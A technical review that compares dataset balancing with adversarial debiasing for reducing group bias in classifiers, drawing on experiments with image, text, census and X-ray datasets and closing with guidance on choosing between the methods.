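Part of the measured amplification may arise simply because the attackers received numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. A score can show how strongly an image resembles a typical handbag photograph, for example, and so carry more information about gender than a plain "yes". This affects all four versions of the model, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute values.

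Combining the methods gave the lowest amplification but also the lowest F1. Adding balancing to adversarial debiasing reduced amplification by another two points on each dataset, but lowered F1 by 13.6 points on COCO and 7.5 on imSitu.

As with downsampling on Bios, that loss combines two effects. Balancing discarded 73% of the COCO images, and the test images kept their original skew, so gender was still a useful clue. The researchers did not report results for a model trained on 6,156 randomly chosen images, which would help separate the two effects.

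A milder version of balancing suggests that dataset size mattered a great deal. When either gender could appear up to twice as often as the other with a label, 15,473 COCO images remained. F1 was 51.95, only 1.8 points below the untreated model, and model leakage was 64.45%, about the same as with the adversary. Amplification was still 9.73 points, because gender was now harder to predict from the labels. On imSitu, however, the same rule left model leakage at 75.46%, far above the adversary's 62.65%.

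Upsampling would have kept all the images, but it is harder to apply to data like COCO, where one photograph has several labels. Copying photographs of men with handbags also copies any chairs, phones or dogs in them, which changes the balance for those labels.

The comparison also doesn't test an adversary trained entirely on unbalanced data. Every batch for the adversary contained equal numbers of men and women, even when the classifier trained on the original images.

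### Balancing only the adversary's data

Beutel and colleagues tested the effect of such batches. Their classifier used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. In those records, 67% of the people were men and only 15% of the high earners were women. The classifier and the adversary received separate streams of examples, and only the adversary's was ever balanced. It came from a small sample, usually of 2,000 people, with either equal numbers of men and women or the original proportions.

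They also tried limiting the adversary's sample to low earners, to high earners, or to equal numbers of both. They trained each version ten times and tried several adversary weights. Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3%. The groups' rates of correct predictions differed by 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 points among high earners, and their overall rates of high-income predictions differed by 19.1 points.

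The adversary was much more effective with equal numbers of men and women. All the fairness measures improved more than with the original proportions, and results varied much less between runs, but accuracy also fell more. A larger adversary weight might therefore have achieved some of the same benefit with the unbalanced sample.

A short calculation shows why balancing can act like a larger weight. Suppose the adversary knows only that a share $p$ of its examples are women. It gives every person a probability $p$ of being a woman, so its error is $1-p$ for each woman and $p$ for each man. These errors set the size of the gradient at the adversary's output, which averages

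$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is 0.50 for equal groups and 0.44 when one group makes up 67% of the examples. For nurses in Bios, 91% of whom are women, it is 0.16. If the adversary takes the class into account, balancing could therefore triple the strength of the signal from nurses even if $\lambda$ stays the same. This explains only part of the result, because it does not account for the smaller variation between runs.

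In a second test, reported in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues found no benefit from giving the smaller groups in each class more weight when fitting the augmented discriminator, the adversary that takes the class into account. They left the task loss unweighted, and they left the gradient sent to the encoder unweighted so that it would reflect the groups' real proportions.

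For each version, they used validation data to choose the fairest model that lost no more than 5% or 10% of accuracy. The table shows test results from five runs, with the standard deviation of the gap. The Bios gaps are large because this paper adds up differences across four groups.

| Dataset | Accuracy loss allowed | Ordinary fitting: accuracy (%) | Gap | Balanced fitting: accuracy (%) | Gap |
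|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | 5% | 70.3 | 4.8 ± 1.2 | 71.4 | 9.6 ± 5.4 |
| Moji | 10% | 67.4 | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 66.2 | 6.6 ± 4.5 |
| Bios | 5% | 77.6 | 36.3 ± 2.6 | 77.3 | 37.0 ± 5.0 |
| Bios | 10% | 73.8 | 33.6 ± 5.7 | 74.9 | 34.6 ± 6.9 |

The gap was larger with balanced fitting in every row, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Han and colleagues had expected an improvement. They suggest that the classifier, trained on unbalanced data, concentrates on the larger group in each class, so an adversary trained on the same proportions can already find the relevant information.

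The mismatch between $b$ and $c$ offers another possible explanation. Consider an adversary that has no clue to an individual nurse's gender. After balanced fitting, it gives each nurse a 50% probability of being a woman. But 91% of the nurses who contribute to the encoder's gradient are women. The average gradient with respect to the adversary's log-odds for "woman" is the predicted share minus the actual share:

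$$0.50 - 0.91 = -0.41.$$

The encoder can therefore increase the adversary's loss by making all nurses look more male, which doesn't hide any individual's gender. If the adversary's output still responds to the representation, this pushes the encoder in a useless direction until the adversary adapts. The average is zero when $b$ and $c$ match, whether or not they are balanced.

This is an inference, but it fits the results. The gap varied more between runs with balanced fitting in all four rows of the table, whereas Beutel and colleagues, who balanced both the fitting and the gradient, saw more stable results. The two experiments also differed in their data, adversaries and groups. A direct test would train the augmented discriminator with the same balancing weights in both the fitting and the gradient.

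### Combining the methods on tweets and biographies

In an appendix to *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues combined balancing with diverse adversaries, a set of adversaries penalised for learning similar features. They concluded that balancing and removing group information "appear to be complementary". The results support this on Moji but not on Bios. The gaps below are in percentage points.

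| Method | Moji: accuracy (%) | Moji: gap | Bios: accuracy (%) | Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 81.1 | 12.6 |
| Downsampling | 71.9 | 23.2 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Reweighting | 74.0 | 21.5 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Downsampling and adversaries | 72.2 | 14.3 | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| Reweighting and adversaries | 74.6 | 18.9 | 74.1 | 7.2 |

On Moji, downsampling with adversaries reduced the gap to 14.3 points, clearly smaller than with either method alone. The combination was 2.3 points less accurate than the adversaries alone, probably because downsampling discards 60% of the tweets. Reweighting with adversaries was no better than the adversaries alone.

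On Bios, neither combination clearly improved on balancing alone. The gap changed by 0.2 points in each case, which is within the variation between runs, and accuracy fell slightly.

The results are similar on the researchers' own summary score, which measures the distance from the best achievable accuracy and fairness. Only one of the four combinations of balancing and adversaries did better than either method alone. The researchers also combined balancing with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the group and removes the direction it uses from the representation. Two of those four combinations did better than either method alone, and all three successes were on Moji.

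The difference between downsampling and reweighting on Moji may come from the data the adversaries trained on. Downsampling removed tweets before training, so the adversaries' data was balanced too. Reweighting changed only the task loss. The adversaries still trained on the original tweets, in which sentiment alone predicts dialect 80% of the time, so they continued to push the encoder to hide sentiment. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the two versions also had different training settings and amounts of data. Applying the weights to all three calculations would be a better test.

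The tuned adversary weights help to explain the results on Bios. The researchers chose the settings that gave the smallest validation gap at an acceptable accuracy:

| Method | Moji | Bios |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse adversaries | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Downsampling and adversaries | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| Reweighting and adversaries | 1.0 | 0.00001 |

With reweighting on Bios, the adversaries were almost switched off in the best setting. The combined model was therefore close to a reweighted model without adversaries, and its similar gap is weak evidence of what a stronger adversary would do. The result does suggest that the search found no stronger setting that reduced the gap further at an acceptable accuracy. The search may have missed one, since the researchers acknowledge that later work got better results from diverse adversaries with more tuning.

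Combining the methods also takes much longer than balancing alone. An ordinary model took 35 seconds to train on Moji, and downsampling roughly halved that. Training with diverse adversaries took about 64 minutes, or 42 minutes when combined with downsampling. Downsampling to a slightly reversed skew, described earlier, needs no adversary and left a gap of only 11.8 points on Moji, though that figure probably understates the gap.

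### Upsampling with an adversary

Direct tests of upsampling combined with an adversary appear to be rare. The closest is a chest X-ray study by Haupt and colleagues, published in July 2026. They used 26,684 X-rays and set aside 1,000 of them for testing, divided equally among men and women with and without pneumonia. In the balanced versions, every training batch contained equal numbers from these four subgroups. If training continues through all the images in the large subgroups, images from the small ones repeat more often. The researchers do not say whether they sampled with replacement.

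The adversary predicted sex through a gradient reversal layer. Its weight rose from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes of fine-tuning. Each result combines the predictions of five models trained from different random starting points.

They compared the versions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. The gap is the men's AUROC minus the women's.

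| Method | AUROC gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.045 | 0.002 to 0.091 |
| Balanced batches | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.073 |
| Adversary | 0.003 | −0.044 to 0.049 |
| Both | 0.026 | −0.018 to 0.069 |

The combination did no better than balanced batches alone, and the adversary alone had the smallest gap. The intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. Using both methods gave the highest overall AUROC, but it was only 0.005 above that of the untreated model, which is also within the margin of error.

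Using both methods together widened the TPR gap from 2.0 points to 5.6. The model detected pneumonia in 215 of the 250 men who had it, up from 205, and in 201 of the 250 women who had it, up from 200. False alarms became more equal, falling from 73 to 69 among women without pneumonia and rising from 55 to 63 among men without it. The researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each model, which also affects these counts.

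Averaged over people with and without pneumonia, the model was 4.6 points more accurate for men than for women before the changes and 4.0 points more accurate afterwards. A standard adversary can miss this kind of gap on balanced data, as the previous section's example with rates of 90% and 60% showed. An adversary that takes the class into account might have reduced the gap, but Haupt and colleagues did not test one.

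Studies of other combinations give mixed results. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested 50 combinations of nine fairness methods, none of which used resampling or an adversary, on four tabular datasets with logistic regression. On average, combinations were fairer but less accurate than single methods, though adding a method did not always improve fairness. Some combinations also made results worse for some groups, especially the privileged one.

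*End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021) combines an adversary with edits to the input features that make the protected attribute harder to predict, and with a correction to the finished model's predictions. Using all three gave the best results on two fairness measures. In one case reported in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a preprocessing method over-corrected and left the models biased in the opposite direction. Adding another step during or after training then typically had little effect.

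### When balancing creates a conflict

Balancing can make an adversary's task harder. Schrouff and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the class affects the input, as when a biography mentions hospital wards because its subject is a nurse, from tasks in which the input affects the class, as when a review is rated helpful because of what it says.

In biographies, the two methods should work together. If the words that describe a job depend only on the occupation, they become independent of gender once occupation and gender are independent in the data. Removing those words would then not help hide gender from the adversary.

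The situation is different for reviews. Suppose half of the reviews in each of two groups are good, but readers are more generous to group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good reviews rated helpful | 100% | 60% |
| Bad reviews rated helpful | 40% | 0% |

In the original data, half of each group's reviews are good, so quality doesn't help predict the group. But 70% of group A's reviews are rated helpful, compared with 30% of group B's. Within-class balancing gives the helpful and unhelpful reviews in each group equal total weight. All of group A's unhelpful reviews are bad, so giving them more weight lowers the group's share of good reviews to 36%. All of group B's helpful reviews are good, so giving them more weight raises its share to 64%.

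After balancing, an adversary could predict the group correctly 64% of the time from quality alone. Adversarial training would therefore push the encoder to remove information about quality, the feature that the classifier should use. Without balancing, adversarial training would not have this effect.

For tasks like this, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalizing dependence between predictions and groups, without balancing first. Their analysis covers such penalties rather than adversaries, but it should carry over in principle because standard adversarial training is meant to produce the same independence. They also note that researchers have not extensively studied how balancing affects other methods.

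### A recommended order of steps

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for combining upsampling with an adversary, so the following order is partly inferred from the results above.

1. Decide whether the class shapes the input or the input shapes the class. If the input shapes the class, compare an adversary on the original data with one on balanced data, because balancing may create a new conflict. This follows from the theory, not from tests with adversaries.

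2. Train one model without either method and one with within-class balance alone. On Bios, balancing alone did about as well as balancing with adversaries and was simpler to train.

3. If a gap remains, adjust the group shares on validation data before adding an adversary. This requires only one extra setting. The evidence that it helps comes mainly from Moji.

4. If the gap is still too large, add an adversary and use the same upsampled batches for the task loss, the adversary's fitting and the gradient to the encoder. A gradient reversal layer does this automatically. The success of downsampling with adversaries on Moji supports using balanced data throughout, as does the failure of the two experiments that balanced only one of the three calculations. Applying the advice to upsampling is an inference.

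5. Give the adversary the true class, so that it can detect differences within classes that cancel out overall. The reason is mathematical, since none of the experiments above tested such an adversary with balanced data throughout.

6. Introduce the adversary gradually. Wang and colleagues first trained the classifier until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary, and only then let the adversary affect the rest of the network. Haupt and colleagues raised the adversary weight from zero. Neither team reported what happened without these precautions.

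7. Tune the adversary weight again after balancing, and include zero and very small values in the search. Balancing changes the strength of the adversary's signal, and the best weights in *Balancing out Bias* ranged from 0.00001 to 1.6.

8. Keep the adversary only if it improves on balancing alone at a similar accuracy across several runs. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, repeated a small experiment without balancing on five random splits of the data. Compared with logistic regression, their adversarial model narrowed the gap between age groups in three splits, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one.

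## Balancing or an adversary: results when only one is used

Balancing works better than adversarial training in some experiments and worse in others. Upsampling beat adversarial training on photographs, but adversarial training did best in one comparison on biographies. The results differ partly because of the data and test sets, and partly because of how the researchers tuned the methods and chose which results to report.

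### Objects in color and grayscale

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten object classes. The protected attribute was replaced by whether an image was in color or grayscale. They converted 5% of the training images to grayscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five, so each class had 4,750 images of one kind and 250 of the other. The test set contained every photograph in both versions, so a model lost accuracy if it used color to identify the object.

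Training on the skewed images hurt accuracy more than removing color from all the training images. A network trained on the skewed images classified 89.0% of the color test images correctly, while the same kind of network trained only on grayscale images classified 93.0% of them correctly.

The table shows averages over five runs. The bias column measures how unevenly the model's predictions of each class split between color and grayscale images. It is the larger of the two shares minus one half, averaged over the classes, so zero is ideal.

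| Method | Accuracy (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 88.5 | 0.074 |
| Upsampling | 89.1 | 0.066 |
| Adversary with uniform-confusion loss | 83.8 | 0.101 |
| Adversary with gradient projection | 84.1 | 0.094 |
| Predicting object and color together, then correcting | 90.3 | 0.040 |
| Separate classifiers for color and grayscale | 92.0 | 0.004 |

Upsampling helped only slightly. It drew each of the 250 rarer images in a class 19 times as often as each of the others. Random cropping and mirroring made the copies differ, and without them accuracy fell ten points to 79.2%. An ordinary model would probably also lose accuracy without cropping and mirroring, so the drop may overstate the harm from repeating images.

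Both adversaries lowered accuracy by more than four points and increased the bias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *redundant encoding*, as in their loan example, where occupation revealed gender but was also needed for the decision. Here, the object class alone predicts color with 95% accuracy.

The adversaries did remove some information. A linear classifier trained on the network's features distinguished color from grayscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. But the researchers applied adversarial training to the skewed images, so the experiment does not show how well the adversaries would have worked after balancing.

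The two most accurate methods used the color labels instead of hiding color. One treated "color cat" and "grayscale cat" as separate classes, 20 in all, and divided each predicted probability by that subgroup's share of the training data. The researchers checked that this model's higher accuracy was not simply due to its larger size. They had to average five ordinary networks to reach a similar accuracy of 90.0%.

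The other method gave color and grayscale images separate output layers on top of a shared network. Each training image updated the shared network and only the layer for its own group $g$. For a test image $x$, the model added the two layers' scores $s_g(y,x)$ and chose the class with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_g s_g(y,x).$$

Adding the color and grayscale layers' scores cancels the skew. Among color images, each of the five mostly-color classes makes up 19% of the training data and each of the others 1%, so the color layer favors the first five. The grayscale layer favors the other five by the same ratio. The scores behave like log-probabilities, so the skew adds the same amount, $\log 0.19 + \log 0.01$, to every class's total.

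The method needs group labels to train the model but not to use it. Using only the layer that matched the test image's group gave 88.9% accuracy, even after correcting for class sizes. That layer had learned five of the classes from only 250 images each.

### Similar groups and distinct examples

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other differences between the two groups. In the last version, they took one group from CIFAR-10 and the other from ImageNet, a separate collection whose photographs they shrank to the size of CIFAR-10's.

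| Second group of images | No treatment (%) | Upsampling (%) | Separate classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped to the center | 89.2 | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| Half the resolution | 85.6 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| A quarter of the resolution | 73.7 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| From ImageNet | 79.4 | 78.6 | 83.5 |

Upsampling helped when the groups looked alike and hurt when they looked very different. In the ImageNet version, the network overfitted the few ImageNet photographs in the classes that came mainly from CIFAR-10. The less similar the groups are, the less a model can apply what it learns from the larger one to the smaller one, and the more it depends on the repeated examples. The adversaries did even worse in the ImageNet version, at 74.1% and 73.1%.

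The researchers also tried a gentler form of weighting, the *class-balanced loss*, which assumes that each additional example adds less new information than the one before. For a subgroup of $n$ examples, the weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, chosen on validation data, accuracy rose to 79.2%, about the same as without treatment. At that value, the formula gives subgroups of 250 and 4,750 examples almost identical weights, so the best setting was close to no balancing.

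The methods ranked differently on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise attributes such as smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The evaluation used mean average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks photographs that have an attribute above those that don't. The test photographs were weighted so that men and women with each attribute counted equally. Amplification compares the gender split among the model's positive predictions with the split in the labels, and a negative value means the predictions were less skewed than the labels.

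| Method | Mean average precision (%) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversary | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Separate classifiers | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Upsampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

Upsampling was best on both measures. Wang and colleagues had expected this because CelebA is large, its skew is milder and its groups are more alike. On average, 80% of the photographs with an attribute show the same gender. To balance such an attribute, upsampling draws each photograph of the rarer gender about four times as often as each photograph of the other gender, rather than 19 times as often. It also has far more distinct photographs to draw from.

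These results are not averages over several runs, so small differences may be due to chance. For the adversarial model, the researchers picked the most precise one among those whose adversarial training had lowered a gender classifier's accuracy by at least one point, since weaker adversaries had essentially no effect. The 71.9% therefore measures how precise the model was with an adversary that hid at least a little information about gender, not how much fairer the model's error rates became.

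### Tweets and biographies

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues compared balancing with adversaries on the Moji tweets and the Bios biographies. Their balanced models used reweighting on Moji and downsampling on Bios. The gaps below are in percentage points. Training times are multiples of the untreated model's time, which was 35 seconds on Moji and 16 minutes on Bios.

| Method | Moji: accuracy (%) | Gap | Time | Bios: accuracy (%) | Gap | Time |
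|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 71.6 | 31.0 | 1 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 1 |
| Balancing | 74.0 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 | 36 | 81.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 109 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 68.5 | 33.8 | 14 | 70.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

On Moji, balancing and a single adversary were about equally good. The three diverse adversaries left a gap three points smaller than balancing did, but their results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 0.4. On Bios, balancing left a smaller gap than the adversaries but was 1.7 points less accurate. A stronger adversary might have narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy, so the table does not show which method would be fairer at equal accuracy.

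Adversarial training does not always take as long as it did on Moji, where the adversary trained for 60 passes through the data for every pass of the main network. On Bios, a single adversary added only about five minutes to a 16-minute run. Training both networks together through a gradient reversal layer avoids the extra passes, but a developer still has to train several models to find a good adversary weight.

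These results may understate what the rival methods can do. Diverse adversaries did better in later work with more tuning, and Han and colleagues say the same of nullspace projection. In *fairlib*, Shen and colleagues also report that systematic tuning improved on previously published results. Better training can also help balancing. Another experiment on Moji with equal groups reached a gap of about 15 points, compared with 21.5 here.

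### Eight methods as the data change

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues tested eight methods while varying the training data and keeping the test sets fixed. The balancing methods were downsampling within classes and reweighting to joint balance. The others included a single adversary, diverse adversaries, nullspace projection and FairBatch.

The other two methods penalise differences in the training loss. *Class-wise loss equalisation* compares the groups' average losses within each class. *Global loss equalisation* compares each subgroup's average loss with the average for the whole dataset, so it also penalises differences between classes.

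| Training data | Best results |
|---|---|
| Moji, equal classes, varying skew | Most methods similar; nullspace projection less reliable |
| Moji, no skew, 20–80% happy tweets | Reweighting and global loss equalisation |
| Moji, 90% happy tweets, varying skew | Reweighting and global loss equalisation |
| Moji, strong skew, 10–90% happy tweets | Reweighting and global loss equalisation |
| Bios, varying class sizes and skew together | Global loss equalisation when both were unbalanced |
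| Bios, varying skew only | The two adversarial methods |

Reweighting did so well on Moji partly because the Moji test set has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. A model trained on data that are 90% happy will predict "happy" too often unless its training corrects for the class sizes. Reweighting to joint balance makes that correction, but downsampling within classes and adding an adversary both leave the class shares unchanged.

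The results fit this explanation. When Han and colleagues varied the class sizes, accuracy changed much more than fairness for most methods. Much of reweighting's advantage in those tests therefore came from recognising rare classes rather than from treating the dialects more equally.

Reweighting also had a fairness advantage when 90% of the tweets were happy. In that setting, only downsampling, reweighting and global loss equalisation kept fairness steady as the skew varied.

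Adversaries had two disadvantages on Moji. As explained earlier, a standard adversary can miss differences between groups within a class. It can also learn poorly when one group is much more common than the other. In the most extreme mixture, 90% of the tweets were happy and the skew was also 90%, which gave these subgroup shares:

| | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
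| Happy | 81% | 9% |
| Sad | 1% | 9% |

African-American English then makes up 82% of all the tweets. Han and colleagues suggest that an adversary trained on such data gives a distorted estimate of how much the representation reveals, which limits what the encoder can learn from it.

On Bios, the adversary benefited from ignoring the class. Han and colleagues explain that the number of classes does not affect it. It can learn clues to gender from all 257,000 biographies at once, whereas balancing depends on 56 subgroups, the smallest of which has 88 people. Reweighting also loses its accuracy advantage because the Bios test set keeps its natural class sizes.

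FairBatch relies even more on the subgroups. It stopped with an error on versions of Bios whose smallest subgroup had almost no members, because some training batches contained none of them.

Han and colleagues also tried a task without classes, predicting how positive a Facebook post was on a scale from 1 to 9. To apply the balancing methods, they divided the scores into equal-sized ranges and treated each range as a class. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, multiplied by 100. A fairness score of 100 would mean the correlation was the same for male and female authors.

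| Method | Correlation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Reweighting | 63.7 | 84.7 |
| One adversary | 69.4 | 85.8 |
| Nullspace projection | 70.5 | 88.5 |

Reweighting made almost no difference, and downsampling left so little data that the correlation fell to zero. The adversary improved the predictions but hardly changed fairness. Nullspace projection did best, although it had been among the weakest methods on the tweets. The researchers suspect this is because it is linear and so less likely to overfit a small dataset.

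### Why the rankings for Moji and Bios changed

The two studies give nearly opposite rankings on the same datasets. On Moji, diverse adversaries had the smallest gap at good accuracy in *Balancing out Bias*, but reweighting was among the best methods in the later study. On Bios, balancing had a smaller gap than the adversaries in *Balancing out Bias*, but adversaries were fairest in the later study when only the skew varied.

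Part of the difference on Moji comes from the added class imbalance, since most methods performed similarly when the classes were equal. The studies also selected their models differently. *Balancing out Bias* reported the model with the smallest gap among those above an accuracy threshold, which differed between methods. *Systematic Evaluation* selected the model closest to an ideal point with the highest achievable accuracy and fairness.

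An example from Shen and colleagues shows how much such rules can matter. They compared nullspace projection with a contrastive learning method, which trains on comparisons between examples. Fairness is 1 minus the TPR gap, and all figures are approximate readings from the same set of trained models on Bios.

| Requirement | Nullspace projection | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 70% | Fairness 0.95 | Fairness 0.89 |
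| Fairness of at least 0.96 | Accuracy 49% | Accuracy 53% |

Nullspace projection wins under the first rule but loses under the second. Reporting only one model per method hides such reversals. A plot of accuracy against fairness over a range of settings is more informative, since it lets developers compare the methods at the accuracy they need.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers compared adversaries with newer methods that penalise statistical dependence between a model and the protected attribute. Both used *Adult*, a dataset of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute.

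Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, add a penalty for differences between the two groups' distributions of predicted scores. If $p$ and $q$ are those distributions, the penalty is

$$D(p,q) = -\log \frac{\left(\int p(z)\,q(z)\,dz\right)^2}{\int p(z)^2\,dz\,\int q(z)^2\,dz}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

In these tests, the adversary lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6% without clearly improving fairness. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of high-income predictions, was 16.5 percentage points without debiasing and 16.3 with the adversary. The true positive rate gap rose from 8.4 to 14.2 points, but with a standard deviation of 8.6. The new penalty reduced the two gaps to 2.1 and 2.4 points, with an accuracy of 83.0%.

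In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) divide the representation into two parts. The first part is trained to be as independent of the protected attribute as possible, and the classifier uses only this part. The second part holds information about the attribute. They tested the method on Adult and on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a face was labeled "attractive". For each method, they considered only models that kept at least 95% of the untreated model's average precision on validation data, and chose the one with the smallest demographic parity gap.

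| Dataset | Method | Demographic parity gap | TPR gap | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No treatment | 52.8 | 36.8 | 84.5 |
| CelebA | Adversary | 45.9 | 26.0 | 84.9 |
| CelebA | FairSplit | 18.3 | 2.6 | 80.4 |
| Adult | No treatment | 19.4 | 9.3 | 76.7 |
| Adult | Adversary | 6.1 | 21.8 | 72.8 |
| Adult | FairSplit | 1.0 | 8.2 | 72.9 |

On CelebA, the adversary alone narrowed both gaps without reducing precision, but it narrowed them much less than FairSplit did. On Adult, it narrowed the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the TPR gap. The six other existing methods in the comparison also widened the TPR gap on Adult. Widening the TPR gap is a known risk of pursuing demographic parity on skewed data, and the selection rule increased that risk because it didn't take the TPR gap into account.

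The adversary was least effective when one group was rare. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled CelebA so that one gender made up only 5% of the training images. The demographic parity gap was 54.0 points without treatment, 52.3 with the adversary and 18.2 with FairSplit. This imbalance was in the overall size of the groups, which is separate from skew between group and class.

The researchers kept the adversary weight they had chosen for the original data, which may explain much of this failure. The groups make up about 58% and 42% of the images in the original CelebA data. When one group shrinks to 5%, the signal from an adversary that uses only the group sizes falls from 0.49 to 0.095, by the previous section's formula, $2p(1-p)$. The adversary's influence would be about a fifth as strong at the same weight. A larger weight or balanced batches might restore some of it, but the researchers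 tested neither.

Another test measured how hiding gender affects average precision as the skew grows. The researchers varied only the difference between men's and women's rates of smiling in the training data. FairSplit lowered average precision by 0.9 points when the rates differed by 5 points, and by 6.7 points when they differed by 45. FairSplit does not use an adversary, but the result supports the earlier argument that hiding the group reduces performance more when the group is closely linked to the class.

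The two papers report different demographic parity gaps for adversarial debiasing on Adult, 16.3 and 6.1 points. Both figures varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 5.7. The papers also used different selection procedures.

Tuning may favour the new methods in both papers, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Liu and colleagues tried ten adversary weights between 0.5 and 3.5, but 15 values between 0.000001 and 150 for their own penalty. The narrow range may not explain their result on Adult, because Shkabrii and colleagues chose a weight of 2 for that dataset, which is within the range. But on CelebA they chose 0.2, which is below it. FairSplit has four adjustable loss weights and the adversary has only one, so FairSplit has more ways to reach a good compromise.

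Neither paper tested balancing, so neither shows whether it would have done better than the adversary. Haupt and colleagues' 2026 study of chest X-rays, described earlier, compared the two and found a difference within the margin of error.

### Choosing a method

Balancing is usually the better method to try first, because it takes little compute and has few settings to tune. An adversary is more attractive when only some of the training examples have group labels, since it can be trained on those examples alone.

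An adversary may also help if other developers will use the representation for new tasks, because balancing does not aim to remove group information from it. But this benefit is not guaranteed. Shkabrii and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the representations of the finished Adult models. With men and women weighted equally, logistic regression was 71.7% accurate without treatment and 80.0% accurate after adversarial training. An adversary that receives only the model's prediction, as in Zhang and colleagues' design, does not train the encoder to remove information that the classifier does not use.

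A reused representation can also lead to fairer predictions without completely hiding the protected attribute. Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit to recognise high cheekbones from the features of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They then kept the representation fixed and trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person was young. The TPR gap was 0.8 points, compared with 4.9 for an untreated representation, but a small neural network could still identify gender from the FairSplit representation 97% of the time. A developer who plans to reuse a representation should therefore measure both the leakage and the error gaps on the new task.

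The table combines the experimental results with inferences from how the methods work. Its entries are reasons to try one method first, not fixed rules.

| Condition | Try balancing first | Try an adversary first |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels in the training data | Available for nearly all examples | Available only for a sample |
| Smallest subgroups | Many distinct examples, or groups that look alike | Very few distinct examples, but many from each group overall |
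| Overall group sizes | One group is rare | Groups are similar in size |
| Number of classes | Few | Many, though the results on Bios conflict |
| Class sizes | Unequal in training but equal in use; choose joint balance | Similar in training and use |
| Computing and tuning time | Limited | Enough to test many adversary weights over several runs |
| Use of the representation | Only for this classifier | For other tasks too, after checks for leakage and error gaps |

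## Missing labels, tiny subgroups and several protected attributes

Within-class balancing needs a group label for every training example and enough distinct people in every subgroup. A developer who considers a second protected attribute may lack either or both.

In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues combined gender with economic status on Bios. The second label says whether a person is based in a wealthy country, judging by the first sentence of the biography. Only 28% of the biographies have both labels. That leaves 72,578 training examples, including 221 rappers:

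| Group | Rappers | Copies to match the largest group | Within-class weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, wealthy countries | 165 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Men, other countries | 34 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Women, wealthy countries | 20 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Women, other countries | 2 | 83 | 28 |

Upsampling would repeat each of the last two women about 80 times, so the model could learn to treat anything peculiar to their biographies as evidence for "rapper". Joint balance would repeat each woman about 5,000 times to match the roughly 10,000 male professors from wealthy countries. Joint downsampling would keep only 224 of the 72,578 biographies.

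The shortage arises mainly because both groups are small. Women make up 10% of these rappers, and people from less wealthy countries make up 16%. Even if the two attributes were independent, only about four of the 221 rappers would be women from less wealthy countries.

### How the number of subgroups grows

With several protected attributes, the number of subgroups is the number of classes times the number of values of each attribute:

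$$|C| \times |G_1| \times |G_2| \times \dots \times |G_k|.$$

For the 28 occupations and 257,478 training biographies in Bios, attributes with two values each would give:

| Protected attributes | Subgroups | Average examples per subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 4,598 |
| 2 | 112 | 2,299 |
| 5 | 896 | 287 |
| 10 | 28,672 | 9 |

These averages are optimistic because they assume that every biography has every label and that the subgroups are equal in size. The number of subgroups also grows faster when attributes have more values. To balance by age, for example, a developer must first divide ages into bands, and each extra band adds subgroups.

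Balancing each attribute separately requires fewer counts but can leave combinations of attributes unbalanced. Suppose 100 nurses consist of 40 women and 10 men from wealthy countries, and 10 women and 40 men from other countries. Half are women and half are from wealthy countries, so each attribute is balanced, but some combinations are four times as common as others.

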